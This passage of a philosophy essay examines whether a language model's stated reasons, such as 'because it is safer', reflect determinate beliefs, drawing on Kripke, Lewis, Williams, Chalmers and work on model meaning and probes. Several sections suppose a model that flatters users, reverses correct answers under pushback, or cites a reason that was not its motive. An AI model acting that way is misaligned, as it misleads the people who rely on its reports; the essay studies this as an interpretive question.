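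"Safer" can be reinterpreted in the same way. One drug is *quafer* than another if the patient is under 110 years old and the drug is safer, or if the patient is 110 or older and the drug is cheaper. If every patient a model has dealt with was under 110, then the safer drug has also been the quafer one in every case so far, and the record gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

We could ask the model about a 112-year-old patient. If it recommends the safer drug although the other is cheaper, it doesn't mean *quafer*. But we can then define a new word that departs from "safer" only at age 150, or only in cases too long to describe in any prompt the model can read. The model could explain that by "safer" it means "less harmful, whatever the patient's age", but this wouldn't settle the matter, since the sceptic can reinterpret "harmful" in the same way.

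Kripke's deeper objection to relying on what a speaker would do was that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the model recommends the cheaper and more dangerous drug for the patient of 112. It would give the same answer whether it had misapplied "safer" or correctly applied "quafer". We can predict the answer from the model's dispositions, but whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the model meant. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that nothing about an individual taken alone settles what she means. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with those of her community often enough, and the community treats the exceptions as errors. On this view, users who correct a model would help determine what it means.

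### Trading belief against value

The remaining argument is numerical, and it applies even if we already know the possible contents. In the previous section, we inferred that a system's credence that drug A is safe was 0.6 because it would pay up to 6 units for a ticket worth 10 if A is safe and nothing otherwise.

Let p(s) be the system's credence in a state of the world *s*, and let u(o, s) be how much it values outcome *o* in that state. Choose any other credences p′ you like, as long as p′(s) is above zero wherever p(s) is. Then set

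u′(o, s) = u(o, s) × p(s) / p′(s).

Multiplying both sides by p′(s) gives p′(s) × u′(o, s) = p(s) × u(o, s). A state with zero credence on both assignments adds nothing to either total. An expected value is a sum of these products, so every option keeps the same expected value. The new credences and values therefore predict the same choice in every possible bet.

For instance, we can raise the credence that A is safe from 0.6 to 0.8 if we multiply values by 0.75 (0.6/0.8) in the state where A is safe and by 2 (0.4/0.2) in the state where it is not.

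| | Value if A is safe | Value if A is unsafe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, credence 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Sure 6 units, credence 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ticket, credence 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Sure 6 units, credence 0.8 | 4.5 | 12 | 6 |

The calculation in the previous section excluded this by assuming that a unit is worth the same to the system whether or not A is safe, which decision theorists call state-independence. Checking that the system always prefers more units to fewer wouldn't confirm this assumption, because both multipliers are positive, so more units are better in either state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a kind of state-dependence that choices would reveal, where one outcome is better than another in one state but worse in the other. The paper also shows that choices never reveal the kind in the table.

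Attitudes to risk allow a further trade-off, even if values don't depend on the state. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.8 that A is safe, but when it decides, it treats an 80% chance like a 60% chance and a 20% chance like a 40% chance. It will pay up to 6 for our ticket, which pays 10 if A is safe, and up to 4 for a ticket that pays 10 if A is unsafe. A system with a credence of 0.6 and no special attitude to risk would do the same.

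State-independence assumes that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event in question happens. With people, we can choose a suitable prize because we know roughly what they use money for. Money is a reasonable prize for a bet on a horse race, but a poor one for a bet on whether you will survive an operation. A language model has no living expenses, and a "unit" in an experiment may have no use outside it. We could tell the model to value all units equally, but then we would need to know whether its values had changed or only its answers. The assumption may still be a reasonable default, because nothing in the set-up gives the model a reason to want units more if the drug is dangerous. But this argument depends on a judgment about what it would be reasonable for the model to value, which its choices alone can't establish.

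### Natural properties

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis replied to Putnam that an interpretation has to fit and should also, as far as possible, assign natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Williams illustrates this with "green" and "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If two interpretations fit equally well, the one that assigns *green* is better than the one that assigns *grue*.

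Lewis's proposal counts against "quafer" for the same reason. It also counts against the swapped interpretation of "safer than", which we can't state without naming the two drugs that changed places. Williams accepts that some such proposal might work, but points out that we would need to say what makes an everyday property natural without relying on facts about meaning, and how much naturalness counts when it conflicts with fit.

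Naturalness may not help decide between the rival interpretations that matter most in practice. "Causes fewer serious harms to patients" covers strokes, birth defects and kidney failure, which have little in common apart from being bad for people. "Has the higher entry in the safety row" is simple by comparison. If naturalness counted for a lot, it could favour interpreting the model's state as being about the table. Naturalness also has no obvious bearing on whether a credence is 0.6 or 0.8. A general preference for simplicity might favour values that stay the same across states, but an agent's values need not be simple.

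### Substantive rationality

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) prefers a more demanding standard of rationality. He argues that the correct interpretation of the states between an agent's perceptions and its intentions is the one that makes the agent most rational. This means substantively as well as structurally rational, so coherence is not enough. He takes the contents of perception and intention as already fixed by their functions, which a later section covers.

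In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) explains why this excludes twisted interpretations. We use general concepts to frame hypotheses that explain what we observe. Twisted concepts stand for properties that aren't fit to explain anything, so an interpreter who assigns them makes the agent look less responsive to reasons.

Suppose a model reads ten trials in which A caused fewer deaths than B among patients under 80, and concludes that A is safer for everyone. If its concept is *safer*, this is an ordinary, fairly sensible generalisation. If its concept is *quafer*, the model has concluded, among other things, that A is cheaper for patients of 110, although none of the trials mentioned prices. The first interpretation makes the model a better reasoner, so it is the correct one on Williams's theory, and no one has to test the model on a patient of 110 to establish this.

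Imogen Dickie objected that this works only if the agent lives in a cooperative world. In her example, Sally sees red balls turn upwards and takes this for a law of nature, but a demon is hitting them on a whim. Redness doesn't explain why the balls turn upwards, so interpreting Sally as thinking about redness seems no better than interpreting her as thinking about its twisted counterpart. Yet she can surely still think about redness and the ball. Williams replied that Sally's hypothesis is a good explanation of her evidence even though it is false, because a good explanation only needs the right kind of ingredients. If he is right, a model could have a determinate belief that A is safer even if the trials it learned from were fraudulent.

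Chalmers raises a more general doubt. He finds it easy to imagine agents with no morality at all, and only slightly harder to imagine agents who expect the future to be unlike the past, but very hard to imagine an agent who rejects the simplest deductions or never takes the means to its own ends. He concludes that coherence matters much more to content than good induction or good values do. He thinks Williams could solve the permutation problems without substantive rationality, by letting concepts such as distance and colour get their content from perception.

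Substantive rationality does favor one interpretation in the ticket case. If the trials support a credence of 0.6, then the interpretation with 0.6 and stable values makes the system more rational than the one with 0.8 and a strange need for units when drugs fail. But suppose we offered the ticket to find out whether the system was overconfident. An overconfident system with odd values would make the same bets as a well-calibrated one with ordinary values, and under the repair we would describe both as well calibrated. On Williams's view this isn't a mistake, because the systems' beliefs can differ only if something else about them does. Anyone who thinks that credences are real states that cause choices and can be out of line with the evidence will think the repair assumes the calibration we were trying to test.

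### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would survive, and compared them to scales of measurement. One thermometer can read 20 and another 68, and both can be right, because 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. The scales also agree on how temperature differences compare. A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 degrees and 18. Interpretations might likewise use different words and numbers to record the same facts about an agent.

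The comparison is exact for the values in an expected-utility calculation, since doubling them all and adding 30 leaves every preference the same. Less obviously, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that credences can also be put in a very different format. We can replace each credence *p* with 10 to the power *p* if we also change the rule for combining credences with values. Under the new rule, we raise each new credence to the power of the value, then multiply the results. The ticket and a sure 6 units then both come out at 10 to the power 6. The new credences look nothing like probabilities, but taking the base-10 logarithm of each one recovers the original.

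The trade-off between belief and value, by contrast, has no fixed conversion rule. A prize of 6 units became 4.5 in one state and 12 in the other. A change of units couldn't do that, because 20°C is always 68°F. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* therefore treats state-dependent interpretations as describing a different psychology, even though they predict the same choices.

This conclusion depends on realism about credences. Constructivists think that preferences are the basic facts and that probabilities only summarise them, so for them all these interpretations describe the same thing. But this view does little to help someone who wants to know the system's reason. If 0.6 and 0.8 summarise its choices equally well, then there is no fact about how likely it thinks A is to be safe, and a report of its confidence can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way it seems to be.

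Even in the permutation case, Davidson's reply may have worse consequences than it appears to. It doesn't matter which temperature scale we use as long as we don't change scales in the middle of a calculation. In the same way, a model that reasons from "A is safer than B" and "B is safer than C" to "A is safer than C" needs "B" to stand for the same drug both times. Williams extends the permutation argument to show that if reference is as indeterminate as Davidson allowed, it is also indeterminate whether our words keep their reference from one moment to the next. The form of the argument would still be valid, but its validity would no longer assure us that a particular piece of reasoning was good. Williams considers that unacceptable. He doesn't think the same worry obviously applies to milder cases like Quine's rabbits, where all the candidate referents are closely related.

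### When indeterminacy changes the reason

Indeterminacy is harmful to a self-report if the surviving interpretations give the system different reasons, and is harmless otherwise. Quine's rabbit stages are harmless. So is the swap of A and B, if we leave aside Williams's worry about reasoning over time, because the model's reason is true in the same circumstances on either interpretation. Shuffling possibilities would be harmful, since it would turn a reason about safety into a reason about price, but evidence and action rule out at least the simple case.

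Bent concepts are harmful only in some cases. If the patient is 40, a doctor who hears that A is "safer" will look at the same trial results whether the model means *safer* or *quafer*. If the patient is 112, the doctor might unknowingly be taking advice about cost. Similarly, the ambiguity between harm to patients and the safety row is harmful only when the table is misleading, but misleading tables are much more common than patients aged 112.

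The trade-off between belief and value can reverse the reason we attribute to the system. Suppose it buys the ticket for 5 units. If its credence that A is safe is 0.6, it buys the ticket because it thinks A is probably safe. But we can also give it a credence of 0.3, if we multiply values by 2 where A is safe and by 4/7 where it isn't. The ticket is still worth 6. The system now thinks A is probably *unsafe*, so a doctor would be wrong to infer from the purchase that it considers the drug safe. It buys the ticket because a unit is worth three and a half times as much to it if A is safe.

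These arguments apply to people as well as to AI. Quine, Putnam and Kripke were writing about people, and a human gambler's credences are open to the same trade-off. But we can take more for granted with people. We assume that they need roughly what we need and learn from evidence roughly as we do, which rules out most of the strange interpretations before we consider them. Williams wants his theory to cover octopuses, aliens and future general AI, and allows that their internal states may have a different structure from ours. But he concedes in *The Metaphysics of Representation* that predicting what an alien's concepts pick out would require an account of its psychology and of what is rational for it, which we don't have readily available.

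In other respects models are easier to interpret than people. A researcher can test the same weights on a thousand versions of a question, starting from the same point each time. This can rule out many bent concepts that no one could rule out for a person, who would remember the earlier questions. But more bets would never show how much a unit is worth to the model when the drug is unsafe. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies like this, and that theorists increasingly combine such theories with facts about what information the states carry.

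## Whether a language model has a stable set of states to interpret

Theories that fix content by rational fit need an agent whose states are supposed to fit together. Lewis's Karl had one body and one history, so everything he did was evidence about the same mind. When a language model writes "because it is safer", the agent is harder to identify. It could be the set of weights, which may be serving thousands of users at that moment, or the single conversation, which may have begun a minute ago. It could also be the assistant, the character that the developers trained the model to produce and in whose voice the sentence is written. The same reason can fit one candidate's other behavior and conflict with another's.

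### Weights, conversations and characters

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation. He reaches this view by elimination, and Congdon (2025) sets out the steps in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. He rules out the weights because they are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. He rules out a particular piece of hardware because it handles many conversations at once and any one conversation can move between machines. He also rules out a running copy of the model that stays the same as it moves between machines, because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user will still seem to be talking to the same interlocutor. That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so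 far from the one before.

Jonathan Birch concludes that the persisting interlocutor is an illusion. In a passage quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may handle successive steps of one conversation, and says that only a textual record continues between them. He compares this to one doctor taking over from another with the clinical notes. If the first doctor prescribed drug A, the second can read that she did and say why he himself would have done so, but he can't remember her reasons.

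This comparison understates how much a model can recover from a transcript. A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, computes an internal state for every token, using the states of earlier tokens. When a second copy with the same weights receives the transcript, it computes those states again, including the ones that led to the choice of A. The second doctor can't reproduce his colleague's brain states from her notes. But if the service has switched to a different model, the new model will compute different states and will be explaining a choice that another system made.

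Keeling and Street's main reply is that Birch should look for the character in the exchange between user and model, where each is predicting the other, so the character can survive a change of model. They compare this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two friends play a queen and a bard. There are only two minds at the table, even though we could predict much of the game by giving the queen and the bard beliefs of their own, because the players' beliefs and desires explain the game more simply and robustly. They argue that a chatbot conversation has no such simpler explanation, and that attributing mental states to the character is the most efficient way to predict it. On Dennett's view that is enough for the character to have a mind, though Keeling and Street leave open whether he is right.

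Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that the model ever settles on one character. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. They say a model instead makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, so a set of possible objects remains and shrinks with each question. In the same way, a conversation is usually consistent with many characters, and the model commits to none of them. They don't claim that the network contains a list of these characters.

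A simple example shows what this could do to a reason. Suppose the text so far suits a cautious adviser and a thrifty adviser equally well. The cautious one would pick drug A 90% of the time and say that it is safer. The thrifty one would pick A 60% of the time and say that it is cheaper. If the model's predictions average over the two, then

P(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Once "A" is in the text, the cautious adviser's share of the probability rises to 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. So in every ten runs where the model picks A, it will write "because it is safer" in about six and "because it is cheaper" in about four. The computation that produced the letter A was the same in all ten, so nothing in it made safety the reason in some runs and price the reason in others.

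Researchers can check for this by restoring the text up to "A" and letting the model continue from there many times. If the model nearly always mentions safety, the worry no longer applies to that choice, though a model could also give the same reason every time without ever having acted on it.

The choice of agent also determines which other facts a reason has to fit. Suppose a model recommends the safer drug to nearly everyone who writes as a patient, and the cheaper drug to nearly everyone who writes as a hospital's buyer. It explains its choice to a patient by writing "because it is safer". If the agent is the thread, this reason fits well, since everything else in that conversation may suggest a concern for safety. Lewis's later view would most naturally treat the agent as the model across all its runs. In that case, the best interpretation is probably that the model wants to give each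 user what that user cares about, and safety matters only as a means. If the agent is the assistant character, we have to ask how that character behaves in both settings, and whether it is the same character in each. We can't tell from the word "I" in "I chose A" which of the three agents to consider.

### Quasi-beliefs

Some of these questions can wait if we only want to predict what a model will do. Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that A is safer if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes A is safer. Quasi-desires work the same way. He leaves open whether anything with quasi-beliefs has a mind. An interpretationist would go further and say that being interpretable in this way is what belief is.

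He admits that even simple systems can therefore have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. He does not need the background conditions, mentioned by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that some interpretationists add to keep thermometers from counting as believers.

Chalmers responds to the objection that models are too erratic to have even quasi-beliefs by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model can lack quasi-beliefs where its answers conflict and still have a great many elsewhere, and his experience with current models suggests to him that the core is reasonably large. This seems right about a claim like "fatal bleeding is worse than a headache". But people tend to ask for reasons when a choice is close, as it was in Freedman and Toni's trade-offs between drugs, and a model's answers are likely to be least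 consistent there. Consistency elsewhere wouldn't show that the model quasi-believed the particular reason it cited.

Congdon objects that a single instruction to act as a villain instantly inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. He concludes that these are predictions about the context and shouldn't be called psychological states. His example may show less than he thinks, because a villain who wants to poison patients still has to know which drug is dangerous. If the model now recommends B *because* B causes more bleeding, its quasi-desires have flipped but its quasi-belief that A is safer has not changed. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a model cares about safety than against the claim that it tracks safety. The explanation "because it is safer" requires the model to do both, since it cites safety as a point in A's favour.

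The indeterminacy of interpretation also applies to quasi-beliefs. If the model's state is about harm to patients under one appropriate scheme and about the safety row under another, Chalmers's definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this caution is unnecessary. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They argue that anything that answers a question performs an action, and that anything that acts has intentions and therefore the goal of carrying them out. They also argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows about it, and therefore has beliefs about it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent on a par with human beings. They don't insist that any of these links is metaphysically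 necessary, but they say that an action is strong evidence of an intention, and that only strong contrary evidence could outweigh it.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, that we can observe models answering questions. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) separate what we learn *from* a model from what the model knows, using the example of tracks in the snow, which can tell us about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it. If "answers" means only "produces text from which we learn the answer", then neither action nor belief follows. A sceptic will deny that we can simply observe a model answering in any stronger sense. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't study people's neurons or consult a theory of mind before accepting that they have answered us, and that we shouldn't hold models to a different standard.

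If they are right, the model has beliefs, intentions and goals, but we still don't know which consideration it acted on. Cappelen and Dever describe reasons as considerations we can state in favour of our actions. The corrupt Chancellor could truthfully have said that her sugar tax would reduce child obesity, but that was never her motive. A network of attitudes makes it possible for a model to have acted for the reason it gives, but also for a different one.

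Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal representations by the standards of several leading theories. But they say beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for those is inconclusive. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. But the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts afresh, and the agent's behaviour comes from pretraining, later training, and the developer's and user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

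They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change in a question can change how a model behaves. They suggest two replies, with very different consequences for self-reports. The first is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. "Because it is safer" then has to fit only the session in which the model wrote it. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation, and that the model says different things to different people without believing them. On this reply the model is a stable agent, but its stated reason is false even if it knows that A is safer, because it chose A in order to please.

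The second reply, however, is useful only if it yields predictions. If we count whatever the model writes as an attempt to please, we explain its behaviour no better than Dennett explained his lectern's. A real desire to please should make the model change a recommendation that a user is unhappy with, and stop doing so when she makes clear that she dislikes flattery.

Eric Schwitzgebel would not expect every such case to have a yes-or-no answer. On his view, which he calls superficialism, having a belief means showing the right surface pattern, whatever mechanism produces it, and the pattern can be partly present. A model that says A is safer and recommends it to patients, but ignores A's safety when talking to buyers, would be somewhere between believing and not believing that safety counts in A's favour.

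### Coherence and rewording

We can criticise a model for incoherence only if it ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, which falls short of a norm, from the *arational*, to which the norm doesn't apply. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational.

They argue that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. A false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The standard for a base model's states is whether they help to predict the training text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that best. So even an internal model of the world wouldn't consist of beliefs. When developers later reward truthful answers, truth can become the standard for the states behind those answers, which can then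 be beliefs. But annotators reward what looks true to them, so it isn't obvious that the new standard is truth rather than approval.

The same researchers propose reading a model's strength of belief directly from the probabilities it gives to the next token. Suppose this yields 0.8 for "A is safer" and 0.4 for "A is not safer". The two should add up to 1, so if the states are beliefs, the model is incoherent. This method avoids having to determine what a betting unit is worth to a model. But a model that tends to say yes would also give high probabilities to both sentences, so the results could reflect either incoherent beliefs or that tendency, which is a version of the trade-off between belief and value.

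Some evidence on coherence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property such as truth from a network's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review a series of probe studies on models from before 2025. An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. That matters for inferential role, since a state that doesn't treat "A is safer" and "A is not safer" as opposites can hardly be a belief that A is safer. Later work found that larger models separate true from false statements more clearly, and that this separation holds across different sets of statements. Another study found two directions in the activations, one that tracked truth in general and one that depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. Friedman and Duede see no consensus yet on whether any of this amounts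 to belief.

Behavioural stability is harder to measure than it looks. Take the earlier example of a model that picks A in about 73% of runs. If researchers ask it once in each of two wordings, the answers will differ with probability

2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39,

even if the wording makes no difference at all. A study that counts changed answers would report that rewording had overturned the model's preference in 39% of cases. To find out whether the preference itself has moved, the researchers have to repeat each wording many times and compare the proportions.

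A real shift in a model's behavior can still be ambiguous. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which two early versions of ChatGPT played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, the older version made higher offers as proposer. The newer version's offers didn't change, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But in both versions, playing one role changed the model's choices in the other. People also become more generous after seeing the other side of a bargain, so this shift doesn't count against the model's having preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences are stable. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on whether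 models' strategies in such games stay the same when the prompt changes.

### When behaviour looks irrational

Suppose a model says that drug A is safer than drug B, a user replies "I don't think so", and the model answers that the user is right and B is safer, though nothing about the drugs has changed. An interpreter can either look for beliefs and desires that would make the reversal sensible or stop treating the reversal as something the model did for a reason.

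Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, point out that social scientists have long faced a similar problem with strange behaviour in other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, and argue that these also help us see when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

Charity pulls towards reinterpretation, and with enough ingenuity it can always succeed. Perhaps the model took the user's doubt as evidence that she knew something about the drugs. Perhaps it wanted to please her. Or perhaps training left it with a habit of agreeing, which no more expresses a belief about drugs than a sneeze does. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

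- If the model treats doubt as evidence, it should give way more readily to a pharmacologist than to a child, and more readily to someone who cites a trial than to someone who cites nothing.
- If it wants to please, it should stand firm with a user who has said that she admires people who stand firm.
- If it has a habit of agreeing, it will probably give way to all of them.

The last result would favour a non-rational explanation of the reversal, but it wouldn't show that the model never believed A was safer, since tired people agree to things they don't believe. Cappelen and Dever warn against the performance–existence fallacy, which infers from poor performance that there is no mind. Children make things up and adults hold on to beliefs against the evidence, yet we still credit them with beliefs. The warning is fair, but the more of a model's behaviour we have to set aside as habit or accident,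 the less remains for an interpretation in terms of belief to explain. The choice of A may itself have been one of those habits, even if the model is sensible about drugs in general.

### Starting from behaviour or from the inside

Friedman and Duede think researchers have been too quick to look for beliefs inside the network. Researchers usually find an internal state and check whether it resembles a belief in being usually true, cohering with similar states, appearing across many topics, and being used by the system. Friedman and Duede object that a state of *acceptance* can pass most of the same tests. To accept something, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, with or without believing it. For example, a doctor who can't rule out that a patient is pregnant may prescribe as though she were, without believing that she is. The doctor wouldn't do this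 if the risk to a baby were trivial.

Belief depends on the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to keep the evidence fixed and change the stakes. If a model calls drug A safer than drug B when a child's life depends on the choice, but calls them equally safe when nothing does, it may accept that A is safer without believing it. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones isn't designed to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying the model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying its training, standing instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

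Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about looking inside the model. They say we have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "we have perfect internal access". Behaviour alone may also not distinguish a model that believes what it says from one that says what users like, if both would say the same things in every test anyone runs. In principle, a researcher who examines the model's internals might find that it represents B as safer while it writes that A is safer.

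Perfect access to a model's numbers doesn't by itself reveal what they represent, though. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and then looked for a representation of the board in its activations. Their results depended heavily on whether they classified squares as black or white, or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, so they had to supply the right categories themselves. Cappelen and Dever go further, holding that such research is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model thinks. Friedman and Duede don't go that far, and propose combining tools for examining a model's internals with tests of its behaviour.

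Even the combination does not fully settle what a state represents. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth might have found something else that usually goes with it, such as being widely believed by experts. Similarly, the state in the drug example might be about harm to patients or about what a cautious adviser would recommend. Researchers could look for cases in which the experts were wrong. But if the model's state still matches the experts' view, it could be an accurate representation of expert opinion or a mistaken representation of safety. To tell which, we need to know what the state is supposed to track.

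## How causes and training history could fix content

According to one family of theories, a state's history determines what it is supposed to track. That history includes what caused the state and why evolution or training preserved it. History may also explain what a model's words mean, but that explanation is separate, because a word can get its meaning from the people who used it before, whatever is happening inside the system that repeats it.

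### Words with a history

Saul Kripke held that a name refers to someone because of a chain of uses. Parents name a child, and other people learn the name from them and pass it on. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. What she says is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano.

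Mandelkern and Linzen think language models are in much the same position as Lucy. A model is trained on text by people who were already using words to talk about things, and the model's words inherit that history. If so, a model can refer to drug A by name even though it has never encountered a tablet.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, reaches a similar conclusion even on the assumption that models have no mental states like ours. The obstacle is that Kripke required each new user of a name to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her aardvark has broken the chain. Green explains in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch weakens this requirement so that the user only has to have no intention to use the name differently. A system with no intentions automatically meets the weaker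 requirement, and Green thinks this makes it too easy to meet. If a woman who had mentioned Obama several times told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him.

Koch's argument covers names and what he calls paradigm terms, including words for natural and social kinds, so it doesn't cover "because" and doesn't obviously cover "safer". Green's argument covers the whole vocabulary. It relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a particular language with a particular grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks", knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what either means. If the dog is barking, he has still said something true. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, it wouldn't form words, because grammar played no part in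 how it settled. Grammar does affect what a model writes, so Green concludes that its outputs are real words with their usual meanings.

However, sensitivity to grammar can't be the whole explanation, because an invented language could have the grammar of English and a completely different vocabulary. If anything connects "safer" to safety, it is that the model learned the word from people who were talking about safety.

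### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had the right intentions. They think models have no such intentions and conclude that model outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's simplest examples use ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false, although the obvious interpretation, "baseball bat", would make it true. They conclude that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant.

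They also discuss "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. This is true if we compare Malik with other boys his age but false if we compare him with people in general. Similarly, drug A might be safer than drug B for most adults but more dangerous in pregnancy. If a model writes "A is safer" with no particular group of patients in mind, on their view nothing determines which claim it has made.

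They then argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to indefinitely many possible languages, so its producer must do something to connect it to the conventions of English. Sita does this if she has a concept of the animal and that concept leads her to say "bat", even if she makes no conscious decision. But they deny that models have even these implicit intentions. Software cuts text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and it gives "bat" the same number in both senses. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein data, and nothing in its vectors records that they stand for words. Training only teaches the network to predict tokens.

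Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the outputs seem meaningful because we pretend a competent speaker wrote them, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to resemble an English sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning". The pretence is often useful. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, we are more likely to learn something by reading "bat" as the name of the animal.

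The claim about "bat" seems to be the weakest part of this. The token enters the network as the same vector each time, but later layers revise that vector based on the surrounding text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes how this separates the two senses of "racket". During training, a model does better if it expects words like "serve" and "fault" near one kind of racket, and "din" and "banging" near the other, so its vectors for the two gradually move apart. Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 that found distinctions between word senses inside language models of the time. So a model can have two internal items that can each lead it to write the same string, which looks fairly close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask of Sita. They could still deny that either item is a concept of anything.

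### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- It is meaningful only if they have communicative intentions.
- They have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people too.

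Some of their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". The word keeps its usual meaning, so her answer is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. They also imagine a doctor who wants Mary to have her medication at 6pm and thinks she is in Room 9. Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped at 4pm, an hour ago. He looks at the watch, points at Room 9 and says that she should have it in two hours, so the nurse gives Jane the drug at 7pm. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because his words had a meaning, though not the one he intended.

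On Stone and Stojnić's account, which word a speaker has uttered depends on which entry in their mental dictionary they drew on, and on that entry's history back to whoever coined the word. The word comes with its conventional meaning. Stone and Stojnić compare a model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. Their account also explains Sita's case. She drew on the word for the animal, so she said something false about an animal. Her case is therefore no reason to prefer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory.

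Words like "safer" are harder cases because their conventional meaning leaves part of their content to context. Stone and Stojnić think rules of language mostly determine that part. They give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, yet people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If intentions determined what pronouns refer to, the sentence should sound fine.

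One example about pronouns doesn't show that rules always settle who a drug is safer for, but conversations usually provide more information than a sentence on its own. If a user has asked about a frail patient, "A is safer" compares the drugs for that patient. In Freedman and Toni's fixed format, the word "Safety" most naturally refers to whatever the prompt gave that label. If the user has explained that the safety row is about bottles, the reply "A. Safety." may be about bottles, even if the state behind it concerns harm to patients. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which an output gets its interpretation from the user's prompt.) If the conversation doesn't settle what a claim means, the claim may be unspecific, as people's claims often are.

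### Copies and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think language models carry human meaning. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's book means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Models don't usually copy whole texts, so they add that training makes a model sensitive to whether a string is intelligible, i.e. whether someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language.

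Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members had written exactly the texts that we have, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs, so meaning made no difference to it.

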